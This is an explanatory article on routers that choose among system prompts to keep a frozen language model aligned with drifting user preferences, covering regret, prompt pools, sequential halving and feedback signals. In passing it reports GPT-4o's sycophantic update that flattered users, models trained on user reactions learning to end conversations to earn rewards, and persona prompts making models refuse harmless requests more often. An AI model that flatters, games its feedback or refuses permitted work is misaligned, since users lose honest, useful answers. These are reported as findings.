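# Keeping Frozen Language Models Aligned with Shifting Preferences through Prompt Selection

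## The task: a fixed model, changing preferences and a choice of prompts

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. What it writes depends on its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and on the text it receives. That text usually begins with a system prompt, instructions that come before the user's request and shape how the model answers. An operator who cannot or will not change the weights can therefore still change the answers by changing these instructions. Prompt selection automates this. The operator writes a finite set of system prompts, the prompt pool. A small program, the router, picks one for each request and learns from people's reactions which picks went well. The model stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change during the period in question. The aim is to keep its answers in line with what people want, even when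 that changes.

Scientists who use an assistant to polish their abstracts may change their minds about which words they want, as seems to have happened with "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) found that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in biomedical abstracts from 2020 to 14.38 in those from early 2024, and traced the rise to chatbots. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) followed word frequencies in about 1.3 million arXiv abstracts and found that "delve" and "intricate" began to fall around April 2024, just after researchers had named them as marks of machine writing. "Significant", which had drawn less notice, kept rising. The fall began before the May release of the ChatGPT model that others credited for it. In a small exploratory survey by Juzek and Ward, participants also leaned towards abstracts that did not open with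 "delve". Neither study asked the same people twice, so the change of taste is an inference, though a fairly good one.

People now want a different answer to the same request ("revise this abstract"). Geng and Trotta also tried to fix this by changing the prompt. They had GPT-4o-mini revise abstracts with a bare instruction, and again with an instruction to avoid "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing". The longer instruction made those words less common without changing the model's weights, but did not eliminate them.

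### Why training records the preferences of its own time

Most assistants get their manners from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see a request $x$ and two answers, and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices: a second network that gives each answer $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

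$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Companies also use other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and agreement with the company's written rules alongside whether users like the answer.

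Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons and skips the separate reward model. The mathematics of RLHF allows one to write an answer's score in terms of how much more probable the trained model $\pi$ makes it than the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ did. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for each comparison:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

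Minimizing this loss makes the preferred answer $y$ more likely relative to the rejected answer $y'$. The constant $\tau$ plays the same role as the penalty strength in RLHF.

Neither formula accounts for when a comparison was made. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) points out that both methods assume preferences don't change, so an old comparison counts as much as a new one and a real change of taste looks like careless labelling. Suppose that 600 older comparisons all favour ornate prose and 400 recent ones all favour plain prose. The fitted model will put ornate prose ahead, 60 to 40, although every recent rater disagrees. The paper's remedy, a form of drift-aware fine-tuning, gives older comparisons less weight, but whatever the weighting, the data includes no comparisons made after training ends. *Reading the Room* (2026) notes that *pluralistic* alignment methods,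 which try to represent many people's values and not just an average, also treat values as static.

Training can also exaggerate the preferences it learns from. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had people choose between pairs of abstracts that differed in how many typical chatbot words they contained. People chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time, only slightly above chance. Yet the version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with preference training used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, against 0.6 for the version without. The two versions differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. If it holds up, training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model, which remains after the raters' preference has gone.

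### Three changes that look alike

Suppose the share of feedback favouring plainly worded answers rises from 55% to 70% over a few months. This rise could have happened in several ways.

Users may have changed their minds. Suppose half the users are students, 80% of whom prefer plain answers, and half are lawyers, 30% of whom do. Overall, 55% of users prefer plain answers. If the share among lawyers rises to 60%, the overall share rises to 70%.

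Or the mix of users may have changed. If students grow from half of the users to four fifths, the total again reaches 70%, even though no user's preferences have changed.

The requests may have changed instead. If the same people want plain wording in 80% of emails and 30% of contracts, the arithmetic is the same as for students and lawyers. OpenAI reported a change of this kind in May 2025, saying that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had not seen as much a year earlier.

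Preference drift is a change over time in which answers people prefer for the same request. A change in the requests themselves is not drift. A change in the mix of users shifts the preferences of the user base as a whole without changing any individual's. These cases need different remedies. If the router knows the user's group and the kind of request, it can mostly handle a new mix of familiar groups and requests with choices it has already learned. Those choices become wrong only when people's own preferences change. To tell the cases apart, an operator has to compare the same group on the same kind of request at two dates, which requires having recorded the group and the kind of request.

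Raters' and users' preferences can also differ without either changing over time. Juzek and Ward note that the workers who rate answers for AI companies tend to be young and live in the Global South, while most complaints about "delve" came from the Global North. Some users may have disliked the word from the start. But that can't easily explain why its use in abstracts fell after April 2024, since the people who write abstracts were not replaced within a month.

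### How fast preferences move, and whose

Preferences can shift abruptly, gradually or in a recurring pattern. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models abrupt and gradual shifts in a simulation of people with personal AI assistants. Gradual change is a random walk: the values that best suit the social environment take a small step in a random direction at each moment. Abrupt change is a rare and much larger shock, like one a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis might cause. In a recurring shift, an old preference comes back. For example, users of a study assistant may want hints during term and full answers just before exams, every year. A router that discards old feedback handles abrupt shifts well but recurring ones badly.

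Shifts also differ in how many people they involve. One person may tire of jokes, a profession may adopt a new term for its patients, or a whole society may change its view of what is rude. Tomašev and colleagues model part of this by giving values some dimensions that everyone shares and others that matter only within a community. A router gets more evidence about a society-wide change, which shows up in everybody's feedback, than about one person's change, which shows up only in the few reactions that person gives. Pooling feedback across similar groups helps when evidence is scarce, and the CCLUB algorithm is designed to do this without spreading unsafe choices. ProgressGym simulates slow, society-wide changes in moral norms using historical texts from nine centuries.

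In the simulation, the assistant may also influence the preferences it is trying to follow, a possibility that simple accounts of drift leave out. At each step, the assistant's model of the user moves towards the user's current values, and the user's values move some way towards that model. When the assistant's pull on the user was strong and did not adapt, users adjusted too slowly to a changing world, an outcome called value lock-in. Because simulated users trust an assistant that agrees with them, they may keep using it while both fall behind those changes. The simulation uses assumed equations and no human data, so it shows a possible mechanism but gives little evidence of how large the effect is.

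### The selection loop

With a pool of prompts in place, each request goes through the same steps:

1. A user sends a request, say "revise this abstract for a journal".
2. The router turns the request, and anything it may use about the user, into features: a list of numbers that might encode the topic, the language and the user's group.
3. From the features, the router estimates how well each prompt in the pool would do and picks one. Sometimes it picks a prompt it knows little about, in order to learn.
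4. The frozen model receives the chosen system prompt and the request, and writes an answer.
5. The user reacts, with a rating, a correction or a choice between two answers, and the system turns the reaction into a reward, a number that records how well the answer met the preferences being served.
6. The router updates its estimates. The model's weights stay as they were.

The difficulty is in step 5, because the user has seen the answer from only one prompt and nobody finds out what reward the other prompts would have received. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and learns only about the ones they play. Each option is called an arm. When features describing the situation are available before each choice, the problem is a contextual bandit. Bouneffouf and Feraud (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language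 Models*, describe prompt selection in these terms, with prompt variants as the arms and the quality of the response as the reward.

### Regret, fixed and dynamic

Let $z_t$ stand for the features of request number $t$, $a_t$ for the prompt the router chooses, and $\mu_t(z_t,a)$ for the average reward that prompt $a$ would earn at that moment. Regret is the reward lost by comparison with the best choices available in the pool. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the usual standard for contextual problems, the best single policy. A policy $\pi$ is here a fixed rule that assigns a prompt to each set of features:

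$$R_T = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(z_t, \pi(z_t)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(z_t, a_t)$$

That is a sensible standard while preferences hold still. Once they move, the best fixed rule may itself be poor. Dynamic regret compares each choice with the best prompt at that moment:

$$D_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \max_{a} \mu_t(z_t, a) - \mu_t(z_t, a_t) \Big)$$

An example shows how much the two can differ. Two prompts, one ornate and one plain, are available for 1,000 requests of the same kind. Over the first 500 requests, the ornate prompt scores 0.6 on average and the plain one 0.4. Then preferences change, and over the remaining 500 the ornate prompt averages 0.3 and the plain one 0.7.

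| Router's behaviour | Expected reward | Regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ornate | 450 | 100 | 200 |
| Always plain | 550 | 0 | 100 |
| Ornate, then plain from 50 requests after the change | 630 | −80 | 20 |

The router that never adapts can have zero ordinary regret just by always using the plain prompt. A claim of "low regret" in a paper on changing preferences therefore means little unless the paper specifies which regret it measures. Both measures also compare the router only with the prompts in its own pool, so a router can have no regret even if every prompt is bad and users are unhappy.

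### Prompt selection is not model routing

A search for "prompt routing" will mostly turn up work on other problems. In many papers, the "prompt" is the user's request, and routing means choosing which of several models should answer it. The router in *Scalable Prompt Routing via Fine-Grained Latent Task Discovery* (Zhang, Adeshina and colleagues, 2026) chooses among 11 models, and it beat the strongest of them on average at less than half the cost. *DAK-UCB* (Jafari and Farnia, 2026), which has "prompt routing" in its subtitle, also selects models, as does *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (Hu, Leung and Farnia, 2025). Other systems choose among finished answers. *A Multi-Agent Conversational Bandit Approach to Online Evaluation and Selection* (2025), for example, starts with prewritten responses and learns which ones suit a user.

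Prompt selection here means choosing the instructions for one model. Algorithms for choosing between models carry over well enough, since a bandit does not depend on what its arms are, but the results carry over much less. Zhang and colleagues tested their router on question answering, mathematics and programming, where one model may have knowledge or skills that another lacks. Different prompts to one model all draw on the same knowledge and skills, and presumably differ more in tone, emphasis and caution. The router also learned from a fixed set of about 279,000 training examples, so its success doesn't show whether it could follow changing preferences.

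### When the approach is worth considering

In the simplest case, the operator cannot access the weights because another company owns the model and offers it only over the internet, but the operator can still write instructions for it.

Frequent change is another reason to keep the model fixed. According to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026), standard RLHF can take in an update only by running the whole procedure again, which is impractical when a new regulation or a shift in cultural norms demands a targeted correction. Adding a prompt to a pool takes minutes, but the router then needs feedback to learn when to use it, and an assistant with few users may take a long time to collect enough.

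Some assistants also serve groups with different norms. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". Using different prompts with the same weights can at least provide several defaults.

Speed of reversal may be the strongest practical argument for adapting a model through its prompt. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, the company knew about the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which by its own account quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. A comparison of the system prompts published by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) shows that the old one had told the model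 to adapt to the user's tone and preference. Engineers changed the prompt by hand, without a router, and they were fixing a fault in the product rather than responding to a shift in users' preferences. The episode is still good evidence that instructions can be changed quickly, although OpenAI did not consider the new prompt enough and still replaced the model.

An instruction helps only if the model follows it. Until November 2025, ChatGPT kept using em dashes even when a user's standing instructions told it not to (Engadget, *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*). Even if a router had chosen a "no em dashes" prompt from its pool every time, its users would still have seen em dashes.

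## Building the pool of prompts

A router can choose only among prompts that already exist, so the pool limits how far the model's answers can move. The prompts need to change the answers in the intended direction and differ enough from one another to suit different people.

### Writing the candidates

The simplest candidate prompt names a value. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, asked a model for a short response that aligns with a value such as security or tradition. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, listed several statements instead. Their system prompts opened with "You abide by the following principles", followed by lines such as "It's important to keep very organized and clean." A written policy goes into more detail. *Encoding Values* tested "constitutions" of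 ten principles each, including one on universal human rights and one on ecological justice.

A persona describes a character, such as a Socratic tutor who asks questions and holds back the answers. Personas very different from the usual assistant are hard to sustain. According to *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), training makes models good at being helpful assistants and little else, so a model playing a struggling student drifts back to articulate, knowledgeable answers.

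Worked examples show the model what a good answer looks like, and the choice of examples affects its accuracy. In *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 got 35% of an object-counting task right with four random examples and 42% with four examples picked by the paper's best method.

Candidate prompts can also differ in how strongly they endorse or reject a value. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) uses four versions of each value prompt, from "strongly values" to "strongly rejects". For an assistant that polishes abstracts, a starting pool might contain a prompt that asks for plain prose, one that asks for more formal prose, one that keeps the author's wording wherever possible, and one built from examples of recent abstracts that readers liked.

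A language model can also write candidates. Shi and colleagues describe one pipeline in which a model sees examples of a task and proposes instructions for it, and another in which a model criticizes earlier prompts and writes new ones. People don't reliably improve prompts through trial and error. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), 62 people each had five attempts to make a model rewrite a headline into a given target without using the target's own words. Raters found the last attempt closer to the target than the first only about half the time.

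### Testing whether a prompt works

To judge a prompt, an operator needs to compare the model's answers to the same requests with and without it. Otherwise the operator may credit the prompt with what the model does anyway. Miehling and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about whether they would say a given statement, with and without the steering principles. Their steerability index is the distance a prompt moves the model towards one end of the scale, divided by the length of the scale. As a simplified example, if a model gives agreeable answers 80% of the time and a prompt for agreeableness raises this to 90%, the index is 0.1. If a prompt for disagreeableness lowers it from 80% to 50%, the index in that direction is 0.3. Many of the models they tested moved more easily in one direction than the other, so "be more formal" and "be less formal" need separate tests.

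Adding text to a prompt may change a model's answers whatever the text says. *Encoding Values* therefore included two control prompts of the same length as its five moral constitutions, one neutral and one made of random adjectives. Sometimes a model does better with no system prompt. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), Llama 4 improved without the general system prompt, but Gemini 3 Pro kept following instructions for nearly five fewer turns.

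A prompt can also cause unrequested changes. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite texts to be, for example, more formal or slightly shorter, and measured four properties: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They treated each rewrite as a movement in a four-dimensional space and computed how much of it was at right angles to the request. Even for the best model in the main comparison, Llama 3.3 70B, the median was 0.718 on a scale from 0 to 1, a level at which the unrequested change is about as large as the requested one. Instructions such as "don't change anything else" did not solve the problem. The study tested single requests from users, but a system prompt asking for formality could well have the same fault, and a router that receives only an overall rating would have no information about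 why users disliked the result.

The test requests should resemble real requests in language and difficulty. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that prompts steered Gemma 3 27B strongly in every language examined, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted in only some of them. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that control gets worse as the target behaviour becomes more specific. Conflicts between values also don't show up in easy requests. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) presents ConflictScope, a method that generates situations in which two chosen values clash. An operator can use these situations to check a prompt that ranks honesty above kindness, because the ranking would make no visible difference when the honest answer is also the kind one.

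### A score for value prompts

Abbo and Belpaeme turned this kind of test into a scoring procedure. It needs a set of test dialogues, a frozen model and a classifier that detects whether a text expresses a given value $v$. The classifier checks each dialogue before and after the model adds its response. This gives four counts: dialogues that gained the value ($G_v$), retained it ($R_v$), lost it ($L_v$) or never had it ($N_v$). The raw score is

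$$S_v = G_v + R_v - L_v - 0.5\,N_v$$

A loss costs more than a failure to gain because some values have no place in a short reply. The procedure then rescales the score so that 0 is the worst possible result for that set of dialogues and 1 the best:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{worst possible score}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{worst possible score}}$$

For example, 373 of the 1,000 test dialogues already expressed benevolence. With the value prompt, 418 dialogues gained it, 361 retained it, 12 lost it and 209 never had it, so the raw score is 662.5. Raw scores can range from −686.5 (all 373 lose it and the other 627 never gain it) to 1,000. The rescaled score is therefore 1,349 / 1,686.5, or 0.80. A baseline prompt that asked only for a short response scored 0.61.

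The experiment covered the ten values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The average rose from 0.57 with the baseline to 0.83 with the value prompt, and every value improved, though by very different amounts:

| Value | Baseline | Value prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Achievement | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Universalism | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
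| Conformity | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

(The gains come from unrounded scores.)

This is good evidence that a one-line instruction can change a frozen model's answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The classifier had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.66, and it was right 52% of the time on self-direction, the value with the largest gain. Because the prompt names the value, the model may also have scored well by repeating the name or close synonyms. The researchers tested only Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, an old model they chose because it lacked moral guardrails. They compared two prompts without a router, and nobody's preferences changed during the study.

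### Whether the effect lasts

A prompt that works on the first message may lose its effect later in the conversation. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from the system prompt within eight rounds of conversation.

Newer models drift as well. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues put personas in the system prompts of seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran conversations of more than 100 rounds. Over time the answers became more like those of the same model with no persona, and this happened faster when users brought practical tasks. If other prompts behave this way, the arms of a bandit grow more alike as a conversation goes on, and a user's reaction in round 60 is weak evidence about the prompt the router chose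 in round 1. Few real conversations last that long, but in *StateWise* (2026) the share of instructions a small model still followed fell from 89% to 65% in eight turns.

An instruction worded as a requirement, such as "use short, common verbs", may keep working for longer in a conversation than a prohibition, such as "never write 'showcasing'". In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but met positive requirements every time. The proposed explanation is that the model imitates its own earlier answers, which contain examples of met requirements but no visible trace of obeyed prohibitions. Repeating the prohibitions restored compliance if it had not already fallen too far.

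The router may also need to change prompts in the middle of a conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on simulated conversations of 50 turns. When the models had a single instruction to follow throughout, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. When a new instruction replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its starting level, then often fell faster than before. This suggests that a switch can work, although the instructions came from the user, so the result may not carry over fully to system prompts. The small model in *StateWise* also went back to following withdrawn rules on 9% to 13% of the turns after a change.

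Users' requests can also override a system prompt. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested models on images and text and found that a conflicting user message could cut compliance with the system prompt roughly in half. This is a serious weakness for safety rules, but it may be welcome for matters of taste, since a user who asks for ornate prose should probably get it.

The software company Arize reports in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that frontier models can follow about ten times as many instructions at once as they could a year earlier. This makes long written policies more practical, though it doesn't show whether a model will still follow them at turn 50 of a conversation.

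### Thinning out the candidates

Testing prompts costs money, and it takes people's time if they do the judging. Giving every candidate the same number of trials wastes much of the budget on prompts that are obviously bad. Sequential halving avoids this by dividing the budget equally among several phases. Each phase tests all the remaining prompts equally often, then drops the worse half.

Suppose there are eight prompts and a budget of 240 answers, each of which a rater marks as good or bad. Halving the number of prompts until one is left takes three phases, so each phase gets 80 answers.

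| Phase | Answers per prompt | Good answers | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | A 7, B 5, C 8, D 4, E 6, F 3, G 7, H 5 | A, C, E, G |
| 2 | 20 | A 15, C 13, E 11, G 12 | A, C |
| 3 | 40 | A 29, C 26 | A |

Prompt C led after the first phase, but with ten answers each, a lead of one means very little. By the end, A and C have had 70 trials each, compared with 30 each under equal testing. The risk is that a good prompt scores poorly by chance in the first phase and is never tested again.

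Shi and colleagues applied this method to prompts in a framework called TRIPLE. They treat the task as best-arm identification, a bandit problem in which only the final pick counts. A live router has a different goal, because real users see the poor answers it gives while learning. With 30 prompts and 150 trials, sequential halving beat testing every prompt equally often by 15% on average for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It beat UCB, a standard bandit algorithm for minimizing regret, by 5% and 6% respectively. It achieved this even though its first phase tested each prompt only once. At 900 trials, the methods performed about equally.

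When there are more prompts than trials, some prompts go untested. TRIPLE then uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning. One version groups similar prompts, finds the best group, and searches only within it. Another trains a small model to predict a prompt's score from its embedding. With 150 prompts and 100 trials on GPT-3.5, these versions beat NeuralUCB, an existing method that also uses embeddings, by 38% and 45%.

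Shi and colleagues selected prompts for a frozen model, but their 12 main tasks, such as counting objects and finding rhymes, had fixed standards of success. They also needed only one winning prompt, whereas a pool for people with different preferences needs several. If 80% of raters are students, a prompt that only lawyers like will probably be eliminated in the first phase. Running the elimination separately for each group, or for each norm the pool should cover, avoids this but requires a larger budget.

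### When the model writes several answers

The best prompt can also depend on how the system uses the model's answers. Some systems generate $N$ answers and return the highest-scoring one (best-of-N) or the most common one (majority voting). Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, show with a small example that voting can reverse the ranking of prompts. Prompt 1 gets the first question right 40% of the time and the second 90%, while prompt 2 gets each right 62% of the time. Prompt 1 has the higher average accuracy with one answer per question (65% to 62%), but prompt 2 does with a vote among ten answers (77% to 63%). Voting favors whichever answer the model gives most often, so it helps prompt 2 on both questions but hurts prompt 1 on the first, where the model is usually wrong.

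Their framework, IAPO, therefore chooses the prompt and $N$ together. It does so separately for each context, meaning here a set of weights for objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and cost. An algorithm called PSST learns the choices by a form of sequential halving:

1. Every pair of a prompt and a value of $N$ starts as a candidate in every context. The algorithm splits the budget equally among the rounds.
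2. In each round, it tests each surviving prompt only at the largest $N$ still in play for it. A batch of 32 answers also provides four batches of 8, so smaller values of $N$ need no answers of their own.
3. It scores each answer once on every objective, then combines the scores using each context's weights. One batch thus serves all contexts.
4. Within each context, it drops the worse half of the pairs. After the last round, one pair remains per context.

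The paper proves that the chance of a wrong final choice falls exponentially as the budget grows. Halving the gap in value between the best pair and its nearest rival roughly quadruples the budget needed. A shortcut uses 20% of the budget to test prompts on single answers, then keeps only the few best. This saves effort when the budget is small but can discard a prompt that does poorly on single answers and well with voting.

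Mahmud and colleagues tested PSST on two synthetic tasks and four real ones: mathematics, common-sense questions, summarization, and requests that call for both helpful and harmless answers. For the real tasks, ChatGPT wrote pools of 20 to 48 prompts, and $N$ went up to 32. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, stayed frozen. After subtracting a penalty for extra answers, choosing the prompt and $N$ together scored up to 25% higher than choosing one after the other, and up to 50% higher than optimizing the prompt alone. About 5,000 calls to the model were enough to find good choices in practical settings.

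The preferences in this work differed from one context to another, which brings it closer to serving several groups. But the weights were inputs to the program and did not drift, and reward models, not people, judged helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper leaves deployment under changing conditions to future work.

### The ceiling set by the pool

After the elimination, the router can choose only from the remaining prompts. Suppose norms change and, for every kind of request, the best prompt in the pool now has an average reward of 0.70. Then no router that picks one prompt per request can average more than 0.70, however quickly it learns.

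The ceiling on routing is set by the best prompt for each request, so it can be well above the average of the best single prompt. For example, two prompts might each average 0.70, one earning 0.90 on emails and 0.50 on contracts and the other the reverse. A router that can tell emails from contracts would reach 0.90. Best-of-N can exceed the routing ceiling because it adds a second choice among finished answers.

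If $v_t$ is the reward a fully satisfactory answer would earn, the total shortfall on request $t$ has two parts:

$$v_t - \mu_t(z_t,a_t) = \underbrace{v_t - \max_a \mu_t(z_t,a)}_{\text{gap left by the pool}} + \underbrace{\max_a \mu_t(z_t,a) - \mu_t(z_t,a_t)}_{\text{dynamic regret}}$$

Better routing reduces only the second part. A router that averages a reward of 0.69 in a pool with a ceiling of 0.70 has a regret of only 0.01. A router that averages 0.82 under a ceiling of 0.90 has a regret of 0.08, but its users get much better answers. Operators should therefore track the reward itself. If it falls and stays low after the router has tried every prompt under the new conditions, the problem is probably the pool.

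### How many prompts to keep

A larger pool is more likely to contain a prompt that suits a future norm, but each prompt gets less feedback. Suppose 600 users rate their answers each week as good or bad and the router tries all prompts equally. Each prompt then gets 150 ratings in a pool of four, but only 30 in a pool of 20, the size used in one tutoring experiment. If 70% of users like one prompt's answers and 80% like another's, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points in the small pool and 11 in the large one, which is more than the 10-point difference itself. A good router soon stops trying bad prompts, which leaves more ratings for the better ones, but it has to repeat some of this testing whenever preferences change.

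Near-duplicates make this worse without widening the range. Ten polite rewordings of "write plainly" are useful in the search for the best one, but only the best should stay in the pool afterwards. It seems better to fill the remaining places with prompts for changes that are plausible but haven't happened yet, such as a shift towards shorter answers.

### Changing and reviewing the pool

An operator should add a prompt when some group gets poor answers from every existing one, or when a known change, such as a new regulation, is coming. The operator can retire a prompt when another does at least as well for every group and kind of request, over a period long enough to include recurring shifts. For example, a prompt that gives full answers may look useless for most of a school term but be the best one just before exams, so storing it is safer than deleting it. The operator should immediately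 remove any prompt that produces harmful answers, whatever its ratings.

A prompt is worth rewriting when it is the best available but has a clear fault, such as making answers too long as well as more formal. The router should treat the new version as a new arm, perhaps with the old estimate as a starting guess, because the earlier feedback was about different instructions. If the underlying model is replaced, the whole pool should be tested again. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 followed a coding instruction less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the same conditions. This result covers only one instruction and one set of tasks, but it is reason enough not to assume that a prompt will work equally well on the next model.

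With a fixed pool, people can read every instruction the router might use and test each one against harmful requests before release. They can't do this if the system writes new prompts while running. Reading alone isn't enough, because few reviewers would guess from a description of a character how it affects which requests a model refuses. In the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models with personas were at first more likely than the same models without them to comply with harmful requests, and also more likely to refuse harmless ones.

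Requiring review limits the range of prompts available and slows the response to new norms. When an unforeseen norm appears, the router can only choose the least bad of the old prompts until someone writes, tests and approves a new one. An operator can shorten the wait by keeping a standard set of test requests ready and by letting a language model draft candidates, which people must approve before the router uses them.

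## Collecting feedback and deciding whose preferences count

Once people have approved a pool of prompts, the router needs evidence about which ones users prefer. Users can rate an answer or choose between two. The system can also record what users do next, or have another model judge the answers. These signals can disagree, so the choice of signal affects what the router learns.

| Signal | What it measures | Delay | Typical bias |
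|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How one answer struck one user | Seconds, but most users never rate | Depends on who bothers to rate, and when |
| Choice between two answers | Which answer the user likes better | Seconds to minutes | Order of the answers, wording of the question |
| Behavior | What the user did next | Seconds for a correction, weeks for continued use | Often has causes unrelated to the answer |
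| Judging model's score | The model's estimate of quality | Seconds | The judge's own tastes |

### Four kinds of feedback

Ratings are easy to interpret but scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give a thumbs up or thumbs down. The timing of ratings can also distort training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), users tended to give a "love" reaction as they closed a conversation, so models trained to earn more of these reactions learned to end conversations. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily optimized version. That study changed a model's weights, but a router would have the same problem if one of its prompts tended to end conversations early.

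Asking users to choose between two answers spares them from rating each on a scale, but they have to read both, and the choice doesn't show whether either was good. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that rewording the question can also change the result, although the effect the researchers intended was not statistically significant. An operator who rewords the question while still collecting feedback could mistake the effect for preference drift.

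Behavioral data takes no extra effort from users, but it can be hard to interpret. For example, a student may stop using a tutor because the exam is over. Follow-up messages such as "that's wrong" are easier to interpret, though researchers disagree about how useful they are. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that learning from the content of these messages improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) attributes such mixed results to the way researchers evaluate improvements. In its experiment, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89% of the problems users had raised when it saw their feedback and 70% when it didn't. But about half of the feedback in the conversations studied applied only to the person who gave it, such as a request to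 make a pasta recipe vegan.

Judging models are fast and cheap, but they can miss what users noticed. In cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the user's complaint, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge chose that revision 34% of the time when Gemini wrote the revisions and 54% when a smaller model did. These figures are rough because a model decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and human annotators agreed with its decisions only weakly. Agreement was strong on answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, and on those the judge chose correctly 55% and 81% of the time, respectively.

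A judging model can do better when given a description of what the user wants. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026), a judge given a written profile of a student agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. But both the profile and the judge's preferences can go out of date. If users tire of the word "delve", a judge with fixed weights may keep rewarding it. Judges are therefore better suited to screening prompts than to detecting changes in preferences.

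Feedback can also arrive late or not at all. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by giving more weight to the feedback that does arrive. Suppose users prefer the first of two answers in 60 of 100 comparisons, but only 80% of the results arrive in time. On average, the system records 48 wins for the first answer, and weighting each one by 1/0.8 restores the total to 60. On 29 prompt-selection tasks, this method gave lower regret than ignoring missing results or filling them in with predictions. It assumes that the chance of a reply is known and doesn't depend on what the user thought. If unhappy users tend to leave without replying, the correction will not remove the bias.

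### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which RLHF applies to answers, also works for prompts. If each prompt $a$ has a score $s(a)$, a user prefers its answer to prompt $b$'s with probability $\sigma(s(a) - s(b))$. With scores of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, the gap is 0.8, so users should prefer A's answer 69% of the time. The model needs few comparisons because it can also predict the result for pairs nobody has compared. If C has a score of −0.6, users should prefer A's answer to C's 86% of the time. But because only the gaps matter, you can't tell from the scores whether the whole pool of prompts is bad.

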